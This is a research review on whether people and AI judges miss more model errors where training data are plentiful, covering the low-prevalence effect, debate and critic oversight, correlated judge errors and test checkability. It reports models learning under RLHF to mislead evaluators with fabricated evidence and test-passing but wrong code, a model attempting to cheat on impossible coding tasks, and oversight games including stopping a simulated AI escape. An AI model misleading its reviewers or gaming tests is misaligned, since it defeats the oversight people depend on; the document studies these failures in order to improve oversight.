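If models make fewer mistakes in data-rich fields, reviewers may miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets more often the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiments, published by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

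Specialists also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested mammography experts on the same cancers in two settings. The experts missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical practice, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a test set where it was common.

The effect has several possible causes. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people usually raise fewer false alarms as well as finding fewer real targets. This suggests that they demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, and they also seem to stop searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention. Some misses may be hasty responses,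 because people can catch their own mistakes when allowed to correct their last answer. A reviewer who can reread a document may therefore be less vulnerable to the effect than someone who must judge each image once.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including having two people search together and forcing them to slow down. Only one, adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find more rare targets, and it also caused more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports more success from scattering known targets among the ordinary searches and telling people how they had done, but the benefit depended on how often the known targets were of the same kind as the real ones. An organisation could likewise plant known errors in AI output,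 though its reviewers might get better only at finding errors like those.

In the original experiments, people missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence and 30% at 1% prevalence. If the targets were errors, the undetected error rate would be 3.5% at 50% prevalence (50% × 7%) and 0.3% at 1% prevalence (1% × 30%). The rate would be lower for rare errors because the miss rate rose only about fourfold while the targets became 50 times rarer.

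The balance can be closer for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If those detection rates held at exactly 1% and 0.15%, players would miss the more common item in 0.08% of searches and the rarer one in 0.11%. Most model error rates in the hallucination studies are far above 1%, so this comparison applies more to very reliable systems, or to one rare kind of error among many common ones.

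All of these experiments involved images. Finding a false sentence takes knowledge as well as attention, so the size of the effect could be quite different for text.

One recent experiment varied the error rate of an AI tool, but it measured people's willingness to use the tool, not their ability to find its errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which earned them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

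People trusted the tool less after seeing more failures, but the change was small. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents on average, a drop of 20 cents. Their bids fell by only 6 cents. Some participants may have doubted their own ability to write a good prompt, which would help explain why even the highest bids were low.

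Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to damage trust more than failures on complex ones, but the difference was only about a cent and could have been chance. A surprising mistake on an easy task may not make people much more careful. Participants also saw every failure and a summary of the results, whereas someone reading fluent text knows about only the errors they notice, so each error they miss makes the model seem more reliable than it is.

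### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest experimental evidence that a model's errors can become harder for people to catch. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is post-training on people's ratings. The researchers used two small models, now several generations old. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs.

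The researchers trained the models by rewarding them using automatic substitutes for human approval. For the reading questions, these were programs trained to predict people's ratings. For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with only a few of these. Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

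| Task and source of the reward | Share of evaluators' judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

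The last column is the miss rate, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by half or more in every case. The models' accuracy barely changed, so the undetected error rate rose by roughly the same proportion. With the trained models' answers, evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they were not putting in less effort.

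On the reading questions, the trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Before training, its wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards some passed all of the evaluator's tests. The code also became more tangled and harder to read. This doesn't fit step 2 of the density argument, because the programs became harder to check while looking less like good professional work.

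An invented example shows how approval can select for errors that people miss. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers miss 20%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they miss 80%. Overall, they miss 50 of the 100 errors. If training removes every error that reviewers catch, 10 obvious and 40 subtle errors remain. New reviewers who miss the same share of each kind would miss 34 of these 50. The miss rate rises from 50% to 68%, but the number of undetected errors falls from 50 to 34 because the model makes fewer errors. In the real experiment, the models made about as many errors as before, so people missed more in total.

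This effect comes from what the training rewards, not from the amount of text used in pretraining. Each model had the same pretraining before and after the reward training, and the evaluators judged answers to the same questions. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often. Thorough automatic checks can provide such a reward, but the programming result shows that a model can also learn to pass a weak check.

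In later work, Huang and colleagues found that post-training greatly increased the number of confident false answers, but mostly on subjects of low to moderate popularity, which doesn't suggest that the problem is worst in data-rich subjects. Density could still have an indirect effect if developers collect more human ratings on the subjects people ask about most. Wen and colleagues did not compare subjects, so their experiment provides no evidence on that.

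### What reviewers already know

Data-rich fields also tend to have more people qualified to check the output and more reliable sources to check it against. Reviewers in these fields should therefore miss a smaller share of errors, which makes comparisons between fields hard to interpret. If reviewers caught more errors in cardiology than in a rare disease, for example, the difference could come from the reviewers' training rather than from how much data the model was trained on.

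Specialist knowledge can change what a review finds. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a doctor checked 100 AI-drafted replies to patients and found errors in 57, while two versions of an automatic checker flagged 43 and 36. The doctor found more problems with clinical reasoning than either version did, but fewer with clarity and tone. The researchers treated the doctor's judgements as correct, so the study doesn't measure what the doctor missed.

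The dermatology study gives a rough idea of how much reviewers' knowledge can matter. When CORA was wrong, doctors who had first chosen the right answer kept it 65% of the time, and the other doctors never switched to it. Suppose reviewers already know the answer to 80% of the questions in a data-rich field and 40% in a sparse one. If they behaved like these doctors, they would catch 52% of the model's errors in the data-rich field and 26% in the sparse one.

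Convincing citations could reverse that order. If every wrong answer in the data-rich field had a citation that seemed to support it, and none in the sparse field did, the doctors' figures of 35% and 92% would apply instead of 65%. Reviewers would then catch 28% of the errors in the data-rich field and 37% in the sparse field. Real fields won't differ this neatly, but the example shows that greater expertise doesn't guarantee a lower miss rate.

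### Famous and obscure subjects

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared how people checked model answers on five kinds of task at different levels of difficulty: addition, anagrams, questions about nearby cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. Participants, most of them not experts, labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or a failure to answer, or said they were unsure. All the models were from 2023 or earlier.

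The only questions in the study on which people rarely accepted a wrong answer as correct were easy additions and anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, both of which are simple to verify. On hard questions, people could tell that the question was difficult but still often accepted wrong answers.

The city questions are a rough test of data density, because Zhou and colleagues ranked their difficulty by how little known the city was. A typical question asked for the most populous city within 27 km of Toronto. Even for the best-known cities, people accepted wrong answers too often for the researchers to call that difficulty range safe. But this finding is based on the undetected error rate, which doesn't show whether people missed a larger share of the errors about famous cities. Participants probably also knew more about famous cities, so this test can't separate data density from expertise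 either.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to studying data density and human oversight together. Teams of AI agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, carried out social science research on four datasets. In one version, the agents worked without human intervention. In the other, fixed code handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish. Three experts who did not know which version they were judging then looked for critical failures. The researchers counted it as a success when the person refused to publish a flawed study.

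They used the number of results in PubMed, a database of medical research, as a proxy for how familiar each dataset was to the model. The last column below shows the share of failures that remained with oversight, calculated as the failure rate with oversight divided by the rate without it.

| Dataset | PubMed results | Failures without oversight | Failures with oversight | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
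| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 64% | 12% | 19% |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 15,772 | 72% | 16% | 22% |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 5,175 | 64% | 20% | 31% |
| Population registers from Qing-dynasty Liaoning | 2 | 88% | 16% | 18% |

Zhu and colleagues emphasise that the failure rate fell most on the Qing-dynasty registers, by 72 percentage points. They had predicted this because they expected oversight to help most where the model is weakest. But the registers also had more failures to remove. The share of failures that remained was almost the same for the most and least familiar datasets, so the results don't support the idea that oversight is less effective where data are plentiful, or where they are sparse. With only 25 runs of each version per dataset, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

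The remaining share also doesn't measure how often people missed errors, because the fixed code prevented some errors before anyone could review them. In a smaller experiment on the two Chinese health surveys, Zhu and colleagues added the code and the human approvals separately. The approvals reduced failures from 35% to 20% with the code and from 70% to 45% without it. People therefore seem to have helped in both cases, but the researchers did not repeat this test on the least familiar dataset.

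### A direct test

None of these studies measures how the share of errors people catch changes with the amount of training text on a subject. As with authorship detection, a direct test could use an open model with public training text. Researchers would ask the model about facts that appear in many or few of the training documents, then measure how many of its mistakes reviewers catch. Planted mistakes would be easier to produce, but they might not resemble the ones models make on popular subjects.

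The researchers would need a second version of each passage that makes the same claims in clumsier prose. If fluency hides errors, reviewers should catch more of them in the clumsier version. If the density argument is right, this difference should be larger in subjects with more training data. The researchers would also have to test what each reviewer already knows about the subject and let only half the reviewers consult outside sources. Otherwise they could not separate the effect of the model's training text from the effect of the reviewers' knowledge.

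To distinguish a miss rate of 40% from one of 60% at the usual levels of significance and power, such a study would need about 95 errors in each group. If the model is wrong 5% of the time on well-documented subjects, reviewers would have to read about 1,900 passages to encounter that many errors, compared with about 240 on obscure subjects where it is wrong 40% of the time. Using a set of passages with more errors would reduce the reading, but the low-prevalence effect suggests that reviewers would then catch a larger share of them than they would in ordinary work. A good design would give most reviewers passages with equal error rates across subjects, to isolate the effect of training-data density, and give a smaller group passages with natural error rates, to measure how many errors would get through in practice.

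## Whether debate and AI critics help more in some subjects than others

Reviewers can also get help from other AI systems, which debate an answer or point out its flaws. Researchers have tested this in medicine, law, programming and several other subjects, but none of these studies measured how much training text the models had on each subject. Some compared subjects, while others varied the models, the gap in ability or the type of error. Any link between their results and data density is therefore an inference.

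### How debate, consultancy and critique work

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, a small constructed language. The sentences differed in only one word, "klaku" or "krixa", and someone who knows no Lojban could only guess between them.

In consultancy, one model, the consultant, argues for one answer and a judge decides whether to believe it. Here, GPT-4 argued for "klaku", claiming that "krixa" means "scream". In some versions, the judge can ask the consultant questions. Researchers often assign the consultant an answer to defend, which is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use chatbots.

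In debate, two models defend opposite answers, usually over several rounds, and a judge reads both sides. In critique, a model looks for flaws in an answer without having to defend an alternative.

A consultant gives a weaker judge information but little reason to doubt it. An opponent or critic can supply that reason, ideally as a small claim the judge can check, such as the dictionary meaning of "krixa". Debate relies on false claims being easier to attack than to defend, which may not always be true. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that a model may reach the right answer through patterns it cannot put into words. An opponent with a wrong answer but a clearer argument could then win.

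### Where debate beats answering alone

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of subjects, though it is now two years old. It used 128 two-choice questions from each of nine sets. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and consultant. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models (Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro). The baseline was each judge's accuracy when answering alone.

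| Kind of task | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about an article that only the debaters can read (3 sets) | Better | Better for every judge except Gemma 7B |
| Questions without an article: general knowledge, common misconceptions, science, mathematics and logic (5 sets) | Better | Better for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
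| Questions with images (1 set, judged only by Gemini 1.5 Pro) | Better | No clear difference |

Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Debate improved most clearly on the judge answering alone when the debaters could see information the judge couldn't. Even then, judges did better when they could read the article themselves.

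Debate may add little on well-documented subjects when the judge is a weaker model, because the judge and the debaters have probably trained on much of the same text. A human judge has read far less than the models, so debate could still bring up facts the judge doesn't know.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at debates in which one model chose its side. It chose the right answer on 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. Judges were much more likely to reject its wrong answers when an opponent argued against it than when it argued alone as a consultant, but they were also a little less likely to accept its right answers.

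This trade-off could make debate less useful where models are rarely wrong. Suppose an opponent helps a judge reject an extra 20% of wrong answers but also leads the judge to reject an extra 3% of right ones. If the model is right 70% of the time, the judge's accuracy rises by about 4 percentage points (6 gained and 2.1 lost). If the model is right 95% of the time, accuracy falls by about 2 points (1 gained and 2.85 lost).

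### When a critic helps

More recent work suggests that the models involved matter at least as much as the subject. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a critic (the same model in a different role) decided whether to agree with it. A weaker judge, who could see the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was right. The baseline was open consultancy, which has no critic.

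The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1 for telling right solutions from wrong ones. The percentages in brackets are the share of problems each model could solve by itself.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in judge's score (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
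| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 (could be chance) |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

On the same programming problems, the critic helped one judge and made no clear difference to the other two, so subject alone can't explain the results. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges did less checking when they had a critic. With a critic, gpt-oss-20B checked the solution itself in 16% to 31% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, compared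 with 67% to 82% without one.

Where the critic helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs of models, so they treat their explanation as a hypothesis. They chose tasks with answers a program could check and did not test subjects such as experimental design, where a judge might need a critic more.

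If the explanation is right, the density argument depends on how far the critic's ability exceeds the judge's in each subject. Dense training data could narrow that gap by improving both models, or could widen it if the larger model learns more from the same text.

### When the model is much stronger than its overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how success changes as this gap widens. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

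overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

Here the gap is the stronger player's rating minus the overseer's. When the gap is 400 points, the overseer has a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9%. The researchers took each model's general rating from a public chatbot ranking, then estimated how well that rating predicted skill at four oversight games.

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap in general rating |
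|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for a chain of overseers in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, and the chain succeeds only if every check works. Success rates fall further as the capability gap grows.

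Debate's large lead over the other games doesn't show that oversight works better on the subjects of the debates than on code. A judge choosing at random would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. At this gap, the judge does little better than chance.

Comparisons within debate are fairer. More capable judges did better on questions about common misconceptions, reading comprehension and logic. The debaters' general ability made little difference on the misconceptions questions. On another set of reading questions, the judges' results mostly changed little. Engels and colleagues did not compare subjects by how much had been written about them.

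### Finding errors that experts have marked

A judge can be right to reject an answer without knowing what is wrong with it. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on long answers that experts had already checked. The models had to say whether an answer or sentence was flawed and then identify the error. The table compares the models' results with those of experts who did the same tasks.

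| Subject | Experts: flawed or not | Experts: identified the error | How the models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult medical exam questions | 58% | 34% | Almost all did better than a single clinician |
| Arguments about Python programs | 92% | 60% | The best matched the experts |
| Surgery | 91% | 85% | Similar to the experts |
| Law | 90% | 59% | Similar at spotting flaws; Claude models were best at identifying them |
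| Lojban | 92% | 87% | All were clearly worse than the experts |

Lojban surely has far less training text than surgery or law, and it was the only subject in which every model fell well short of the experts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote arguments for both the right and the wrong answer to each question, and experts agreed that 57% of the Lojban sentences were flawed, compared with about 38% in law and 25% in surgery. More frequent errors and weaker AI checking would both leave more undetected errors in Lojban, contrary to the density argument.

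But Lojban differs from the other subjects in more than its amount of text. Its questions were about grammar, and the two Lojban experts disagreed about whether 18 of the 48 had a valid answer. The medical comparison also has problems, because the researchers chose questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong and the clinicians often disagreed with the official answers. A Claude model also judged whether each description of an error matched the expert's, which may have favoured the way some models describe errors.

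An AI critic may benefit more from being given the evidence than from having trained on text about the subject. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) gave four models 24 papers on whether a particular virus causes breast cancer, a narrow topic, and asked for a detailed appraisal of each. Answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano agreed with specialists' answers about as well as the specialists agreed with one another. The models were weaker at spotting contradictions within a paper and at judging its methods, the skills a critic most needs.

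### What human judges know that models don't

The people in the confirmation-bias experiments knew little about the subjects they judged. In the first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 online participants four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. Participants could question GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly beforehand. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

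Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to the model, but accepting its original answers would have given them 75%. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, as in a short debate. This group scored 73% and the other group 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments seemed to help when the model's original answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Across both groups, participants reached the right answer in only 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong, and in 20 of those 72 the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

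In the second experiment, 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. All saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received its suggestions on what to look up. That half scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. Ten people who worked with no AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 freelancers.

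After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who confirms a few true details in a wrong answer may come to trust its conclusion.

Even an unbiased judge should need stronger evidence to reject an answer from a model that is right more often. If a model is right 75% of the time, the odds that an answer is right are 3 to 1, so the judge should reject it only on evidence that is more than three times as likely to appear if the answer is wrong as if it is right. If the model is right 95% of the time, the evidence must be more than 19 times as likely. Judges who know a model's record could therefore miss a larger share of its errors in data-rich subjects, where it makes fewer of them.

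The experiments showed little sign of a difference between subjects. In the second experiment, individual questions varied a good deal in difficulty, but the four subjects differed too little for the statistical analysis to estimate the variation between them. Four subjects are too few to settle whether subjects differ, especially since the researchers had fixed the model's overall accuracy at 75%.

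Earlier work by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging: people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the general-knowledge questions from that work and found that people sent the model fewer messages before right answers than before wrong ones (4.5 on average, against 5.6). A repeat of the experiment showed the same pattern (3.6 against 5.8). This suggests that people sometimes answered from their own knowledge and otherwise accepted the model's answer, without getting much better at judging its arguments. Reading-comprehension questions showed no such pattern.

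That strategy works only if people know things the model doesn't. Suppose a model is right on 75% of questions and a person is sure of the answer to 20%. If the model is also right on 75% of the questions the person knows, the pair scores 20% + (80% × 75%) = 80%. If the model gets all the questions the person knows right, the pair still scores 75%.

Human knowledge will probably first stop adding much in the subjects models have read most about, because the training text likely contains what people know about them. Local or unpublished knowledge may stay useful for longer. This supports the density argument only for errors that come from missing knowledge, since a person can still correct a misleading association, as with Obama's birthplace.

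### Shared blind spots

An AI overseer may also make the same mistakes as the model it checks if both learned from much the same text. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) raises this concern.

The cost depends on how much the errors overlap. If two checkers each miss a share *m* of errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

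*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 4%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss 12%. If it is 1, the second checker adds nothing and 20% of errors still get through.

Models' errors overlap a great deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer, across as many as 349 models. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. If denser data makes models more accurate on a subject, they might also share more of their remaining errors there, but the study did not compare subjects.

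Models' errors can also overlap in subjects with less abundant text. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on a field that presumably has much less training text than American law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

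AI models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation was 0.78 after the researchers removed questions whose answers might have been in the training data, so the overlap did not come from memorising the same answers. Some overlap is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Correlations between human forecasters are typically only 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

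Shared blind spots support the density argument only if they overlap more in data-rich subjects. They might, because models trained on the same popular misconception may all repeat it, whereas models with little to go on may guess differently, as three chatbots did about Adam Kalai's dissertation. But models can also make the same guess about an obscure subject, such as calling an unknown person a politician. None of these studies reports how the overlap changes with the amount of training text.

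### Combining AI judges with fixed rules

A checker that works differently from a language model is less likely to miss the same errors. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested this on AI agents working in a simulated patient-record system. She took 193 correct records of completed tasks and made 416 altered copies, each with one clinical error. Six openly available models and a program with fixed rules then judged the originals and the copies. The program checked, for example, that the agent had looked up the right patient and ordered the right dose.

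| Error introduced | Caught by fixed rules | Caught by a majority of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Test result ignored | 100% | 85% |
| Required test skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Test result or other value misreported | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never placed | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong clinical code | 0% | 100% |
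| All errors | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the majority vote caught 97% of the errors. For every type except misreported values, one of the two methods caught all the errors, so the dozen or so that both missed must have been misreported values, about a fifth of that type. In nine of 40 mistaken approvals that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge had detected that a value contradicted the patient's record but still labeled the agent's work safe.

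The 97% figure probably overstates how well the rules work. Ghafouri also used them to choose the correct records, and several of the errors she introduced broke the same requirements that the program checked. The program may catch a smaller share of the errors that agents make on their own.

Adding more AI judges helped much less than the rules did. Ghafouri measured how much more often a judge flagged an altered record than its correct original. The best single judge scored 0.81, and all six together scored only about 0.85 because their errors largely overlapped.

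Access to evidence made a far bigger difference. Judges who saw only the agent's final answer could not tell altered records from correct ones, and flagged 56% of the correct ones. Judges who also saw the agent's actions and the data it had retrieved were much more reliable. Showing them the agent's reasoning as well brought no overall improvement and made misreported values harder to catch, perhaps because the reasoning worked like a consultant's one-sided argument.

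Extra training on medical text did not help either. MedGemma did worse than its general-purpose counterpart, Gemma 3, and was the only judge to miss tenfold overdoses, approving four out of nine. This comparison is the closest the study comes to varying data density, but the two models may also differ in how Google trained them.

False alarms could limit the use of AI judges where errors are rare. Ghafouri calculated that if 5% of an agent's records contained an error, 63% of the best judge's warnings would be correct. If 1% did, only 25% would be correct, so a doctor would have to check about four warnings to find one real error.

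## Whether ease of checking matters more than training data

In Ghafouri's clinical experiment, AI judges could tell correct patient records from altered ones only when they saw the agent's actions and the data it had retrieved. The judges had the same training either way, so the improvement came from making the work easier to check. According to the rival explanation, ease of checking is usually what matters, and reviewers miss errors where they lack an easy, reliable test, whether or not the subject is well documented.

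### Four kinds of work

A task can be checkable without a precise rule. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give the example of deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Few people could define the task exactly, but almost everyone gets it right. They contrast this with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Timing also matters, because a business eventually finds out whether a plan made money, but by then it may have lost the investment.

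The density argument predicts a high miss rate wherever training text is plentiful, and the rival explanation predicts one wherever checking is hard:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful training text | Common programming. Density predicts a high miss rate, checkability a low one | Essays, business strategy. Both predict a high miss rate |
| Little training text | Rare programming languages, new formal proofs. Both predict a low miss rate | Alignment theory, forecasts of unprecedented events. Density predicts a low miss rate, checkability a high one |

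A common programming task is to write a Python function that removes duplicates from a list without changing the order. Given 3, 1, 3, it should return 3, 1. If a version returns 1, 3 instead, anyone who runs this example will see that it is wrong, however professional the code looks.

A café owner who asks whether to open a second branch has no such test. If the branch closes two years later, the owner still can't tell whether the cause was the model's plan or an unexpected rise in rent. Similarly, people have written about philosophy for more than two thousand years and still disagree about which arguments are right.

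A new proof appears nowhere in the training text, but a program called Lean can check it step by step if the author writes it in a formal language. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the author intended. If the statement mistakenly includes the assumption that a whole number is greater than 1 and less than 2, Lean will accept a proof of anything about that number, because no such number exists. A compiler for a rare programming language is a weaker check, because it rejects malformed programs but accepts well-formed ones that give wrong answers.

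Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A researcher might argue on theoretical grounds that a certain training method would keep a system honest even if it became far more capable than people, but nobody can test this until such a system exists. Forecasts of unprecedented events are also hard to test. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and it doesn't happen, that outcome was only 1.1 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second (99% ÷ 90%).

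Common programming and alignment theory are the most informative cases because the two explanations lead to different predictions about them. Suppose models are wrong 5% of the time in common programming and 40% of the time in alignment theory. If ease of checking matters more, reviewers might miss 20% of the programming errors and 80% of the alignment errors, which gives undetected error rates of 1% and 32%. If training data density matters more, they might miss 80% and 20%, which gives rates of 4% and 8%. With these invented figures, alignment theory has more undetected errors in both cases.

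### Code that passes its tests

Tests catch many programming errors, but only in the behaviour they cover. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied what tests miss in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR (pull request) is a proposed change to a project's code, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems with automatic tests. Four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told whether a person or a model had written each one.

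The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. Some of the AI-written changes had poor style, while others broke another part of the program or did not fix the problem.

Specialists could therefore find faults in work that had passed its tests, even in a field with abundant training text. That counts against the density argument, though the study doesn't report what share of the faults the maintainers missed, because nobody had an independent list of them. The study also used models from 2024 and 2025, which had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

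Some faults don't affect what a program currently does. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition that grades whether a maintainer would accept a change. One task asked models to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others directly to the same place. The output was the same as if it had used the function for every line, so a test of the output would pass. But if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line would go there.

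FrontierCode also checks the tests that models write by running them on the original faulty code. The tests should fail there, because a test that passes has not detected the fault.

The latest version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), puts more weight on thoroughness. If a user reports a bug in one part of a program and a related part has the same bug, a model that fixes only the first has done what the user literally asked but left the program faulty. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch in October, 45.5%. A solution that a maintainer would refuse outright gets zero and the others get partial credit for quality, so the score is not the share of acceptable solutions.

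Human experts also miss errors in code. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, and Cognition's reviews often found unusual cases that the original change handled badly. In one project, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in the accepted code.

Plentiful training data can even make a check less reliable. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes flawed tests and leakage of the benchmark into training data. A model that has already seen a solution can pass the tests without being able to solve similar problems. Models also try to get around tests. According to Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time.

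### Physics problems with definite answers

Theoretical physics is another well-documented field where some answers are easy to check. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. They asked for numerical answers that would be hard to guess. With web access, GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, for an average of less than $3 each. Without web access, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46, although many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. The researchers conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the literature.

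Some of the weaker models made mistakes by relying on familiar formulas. One problem adapted a published calculation from five dimensions to four, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas that hold only in five. This resembles an associated hallucination, because the formulas come from the right subject but do not fit the problem. A physicist skimming the derivation might have overlooked the mistake, but comparing the final number with the correct one exposed it.

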